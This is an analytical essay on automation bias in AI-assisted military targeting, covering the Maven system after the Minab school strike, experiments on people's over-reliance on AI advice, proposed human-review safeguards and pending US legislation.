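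The wording may also matter. Telling users that a system is "wrong 10 percent of the time" gives the same information as "right 90 percent of the time" but draws attention to the errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* ran three experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and one of them varied which percentage the instructions emphasised. It concludes that warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. However, a warning that lowers trust in every recommendation has the same weakness as the forcing methods, while an accuracy figure for the current conditions gives people a reason to trust some recommendations more than others.

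The West Point cadets followed an adviser more readily when told that it had undergone extensive testing, so a label is likely to change what officers do. An exaggerated or outdated label is therefore dangerous, and an opponent can make even an accurate label false overnight by repainting its trucks.

### Showing the source data and its age

In the experiments with Israeli military personnel, providing three points of source data removed much of the preference for human advice. Only some kinds of information also protect people from bad advice. Explanations can make people accept more recommendations, including wrong ones. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* tested this in five studies with 731 people. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem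 unaided.

A date passes that test easily. If a strike file reads "military compound, last confirmed from imagery in 2014", the reader can see the problem immediately and without special skill. A fluent paragraph about why the site is military could take longer to check than a fresh satellite image. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, good source data makes checking sensible even with a machine that is rarely wrong, because the check takes less effort and is more likely to reveal an error.

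The reviewer needs the date on which a person or a sensor last looked at the site, and a link to what they saw. A record may instead carry the date on which somebody last opened it, corrected its spelling or copied it to a new system, any of which would make an old judgment look fresh. Software could also block a target from being forwarded if the last look was more than a set number of days ago, but this would delay sound targets that nobody has recently photographed.

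### How Maven changed after the Minab strike

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they saw an anomaly, common practice was to ask for a closer check by computer vision, which can compare satellite images to look for changes. The tool that could have spotted a new wall or a playground was therefore used only after a reviewer had become suspicious, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

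Since then, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more publicly available information about civilian activity and tightened the procedure for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases, so an outdated record stays there until a person changes it.

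The new order is better in principle, because software can compare images of every target, which a tired reviewer can't do. Whether it works in practice depends on the number of flags. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets have outdated records, and that the software flags nine of those along with 5 percent of the other 990. Reviewers receive about 58 flags, nine of them correct. At ten minutes each, checking them takes just under ten hours, which is manageable for a list planned in advance but impossible during a fast-moving battle.

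The software does not flag the tenth bad record. Before the change, reviewers knew that finding outdated records was up to them, but now they may take the lack of a flag as confirmation, as the medical students did with their alert system. Fully checking a random sample of unflagged targets would guard against this and show how many bad records the software misses.

### A second reviewer

Another person can catch what the first one missed, provided the second really forms a separate opinion. Suppose a reviewer approves 40 percent of false targets and refuses 10 percent of real ones. The table shows what happens if a strike needs two approvals. In the last row, the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and copies it 80 percent of the time:

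| Arrangement | False targets approved | Real targets refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 10% |
| Two reviewers who judge separately | 16% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, the second mostly copying the first | 35% | 12% |

Having two reviewers judge separately cuts wrongful approvals by more than half but nearly doubles the refusals of real targets. A second reviewer who mostly copies the first takes extra staff time and changes little. To keep the judgments separate, the force would have to hide the machine's recommendation and the first reviewer's decision from the second reviewer, and ideally give the second reviewer different sources, so that one outdated record can't mislead both.

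The hybrid confirmation tree that Berger and colleagues simulated saves some of this effort by calling in the second person only when the first disagrees with the machine. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would instead send uncertain or anomalous outputs for additional human review. This works for errors in outputs that the software flags, but it may not flag an output based on an outdated record.

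Specialists in civilian harm are well suited to the second check because they look for evidence that a site is civilian, while the targeting staff look for evidence that it is military. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team has shrunk from ten people to one. At ten minutes a target, one person could review 48 targets in an eight-hour shift, but US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 on the first day of the war.

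### A limit on approvals per hour

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and can now process 5,000. She told GZERO Media (2026) that the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding. If one person spent five minutes on each target, 1,000 targets would take about ten eight-hour shifts and 5,000 would take 52.

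A cap on approvals would force a choice between hiring more reviewers and striking less. At 12 an hour each, ten people could approve up to 960 targets in an eight-hour shift, and the other 4,000 or so would have to wait or drop off the list. The cap would reduce hurried acceptance of wrong advice but delay sound recommendations. Commanders would therefore need to put the most urgent targets first, using a ranking that the machine itself may have produced.

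A cap on approvals gives an officer time to check each target but no reason to use it. The officer could still spend 20 seconds on each one and wait for the next slot. If superiors began to treat a cap of 12 an hour as a quota, a careful reviewer who used to approve six might speed up. The cap works best with one of the other remedies, such as a short written answer to "what would show that this target is civilian?". It should also stay secret, because an opponent who knew the limit could work out how many decoys would fill a day's approvals.

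### Working without the system

Officers who always have a machine's help may lose the ability to do the work themselves, and the loss is hard to see while the machine is running. The trusting crew in the earlier table has a machine that is right 90 percent of the time. If the analysts' unaided accuracy slips from 70 to 60 percent, the crew's accuracy with the machine falls by about one percentage point. If jamming then cuts off the machine, the crew makes ten more errors in every 100 decisions than it would have before its skills declined.

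Regular unaided practice would reveal the decline in analysts' skill and slow it down. Skilled analysts are better able to tell right advice from wrong, so practice needn't reduce over-reliance by increasing distrust. Practising on live decisions would lead to more wrong decisions, since an analyst who is right 70 percent of the time would replace a crew that is right 88 percent of the time. Using past cases with known outcomes avoids this problem. The practice could take one working day in 20.

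Practice with an AI system needs to include the right answers. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had classified images with help from a biased AI went on making the same type of error after the help stopped. Young analysts who learn the job from a system may therefore repeat its errors when they work alone, and take their agreement with it as independent confirmation. Learning the task by hand first would at least give them a standard for judging the system.

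### What the rules cover

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires human oversight of fully and semi-autonomous weapons. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think such software shapes decisions before a person considers them, and that policymakers have neglected it because they assume it leaves human judgment intact.

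One proposal would extend the directive to require one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and careful human review of every such target at each stage of targeting. If there were four stages and each review took five minutes, reviewing 5,000 targets a day would take more than 200 eight-hour shifts. The proposal would therefore also limit how many targets can be processed, though it doesn't set a maximum.

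The directive's future was in dispute in 2026. On 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to produce a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that would write the 2023 version into law, and sent the defence bill containing it to the full Senate (Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026)). The amendment would make human oversight of autonomous weapons harder to remove, but would not close the gap over advice.

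Other bills that senators introduced in May and June come closer to the remedies above. Just Security compared them:

| Bill and sponsors | Relevant requirement |
|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Error rates no higher than those of trained human operators, for systems used in applying force |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | Tests with a realistic civilian presence, and assessments of how people and machines interact |
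| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | More human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Specialised training in human-machine teaming |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly and Cotton) | A study of how AI affects the performance and skills of personnel |

Just Security notes that the bills don't settle how much time, information and independence a person needs for their involvement to be a safeguard, or how training should deal with automation bias. The standard in the AI Guardrails Act also shows why a rule for weapons may not suit AI that advises people. The AI in the bird experiment was less accurate than people, yet people who used it did better than either alone. A rule that only compared the AI with a person working alone would have excluded it, but would allow a more accurate AI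 that a crew follows without checking.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve such systems, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't specify what the training should contain or how to judge whether it has worked.

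Delegations at the UN's talks in Geneva have also named automation bias, but those talks are about autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start drafting international rules, with two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. They left open whether the rules would be binding. The rules may not cover a system that only recommends a target to an officer.

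### Scrutiny, blame and delay

Most of these rules require a human to approve the decision. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who approves every recommendation catches none of the machine's errors. If ten of 100 recommended strikes are wrong, all ten still go ahead, but an officer is now responsible for each. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

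A rule that names one accountable officer could make it easier for others to avoid blame if nothing else changes. The vendor can point to the officer's approval, and so can the commander who set the pace and cut the review staff, even though the officer had only a few seconds to decide and no access to the original images. Naming someone may still do some good, because an officer who expects an inquiry has a reason to ask for more time. That depends on the officer being able to refuse without damaging their career, and on investigators examining the conditions of the approval as well as who gave it.

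Investigators could tell a real check from a formality much more easily if the system logged how long the file was open, which sources the reviewer saw and how often that reviewer refused anything. Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues for going further, with a rule, which the US now lacks, requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. An audit could correct a fault before it recurred, but pausing the whole system would also delay action on targets unrelated to the fault.

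Supporters of faster systems reply that slow checking also kills people. Mackiewicz (2026) observes in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that commanders may have only seconds to act in missile defence and against drones, but still wants human verification for lethal actions. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that AI gives the United States an advantage in targeting and that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" (Good Morning America, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, 2026).

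The strength of this reply varies with the target. Suppose a machine is wrong in 10 percent of its recommendations, an extra check catches half of the errors, and each wrong strike kills four bystanders. The check then saves an average of 0.2 bystanders per recommendation. If the delay lets one in 20 real launchers escape, the check saves lives overall unless an escaped launcher kills more than four or five people on average. A launcher about to fire at a city could easily kill more than that. If a missile is already in the air, even a short check may leave no time to stop it.

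Buildings don't move, so the same check has almost no downside when a force has had weeks to plan. A single rule for all targets would be too slow for some and too lax for others. A force could instead set the length of the check by how soon the target will move or fire, and complete the longer checks on fixed sites before a war begins. Someone would still have to decide which targets are urgent, and a commander who wants speed has a reason to classify most of them as urgent.

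The reply also assumes that striking more targets sooner helps to win the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war with Iran had not proved them right. If Feldstein is right, forces could have spent some of the time that software saved in that war on checking, with little military disadvantage.
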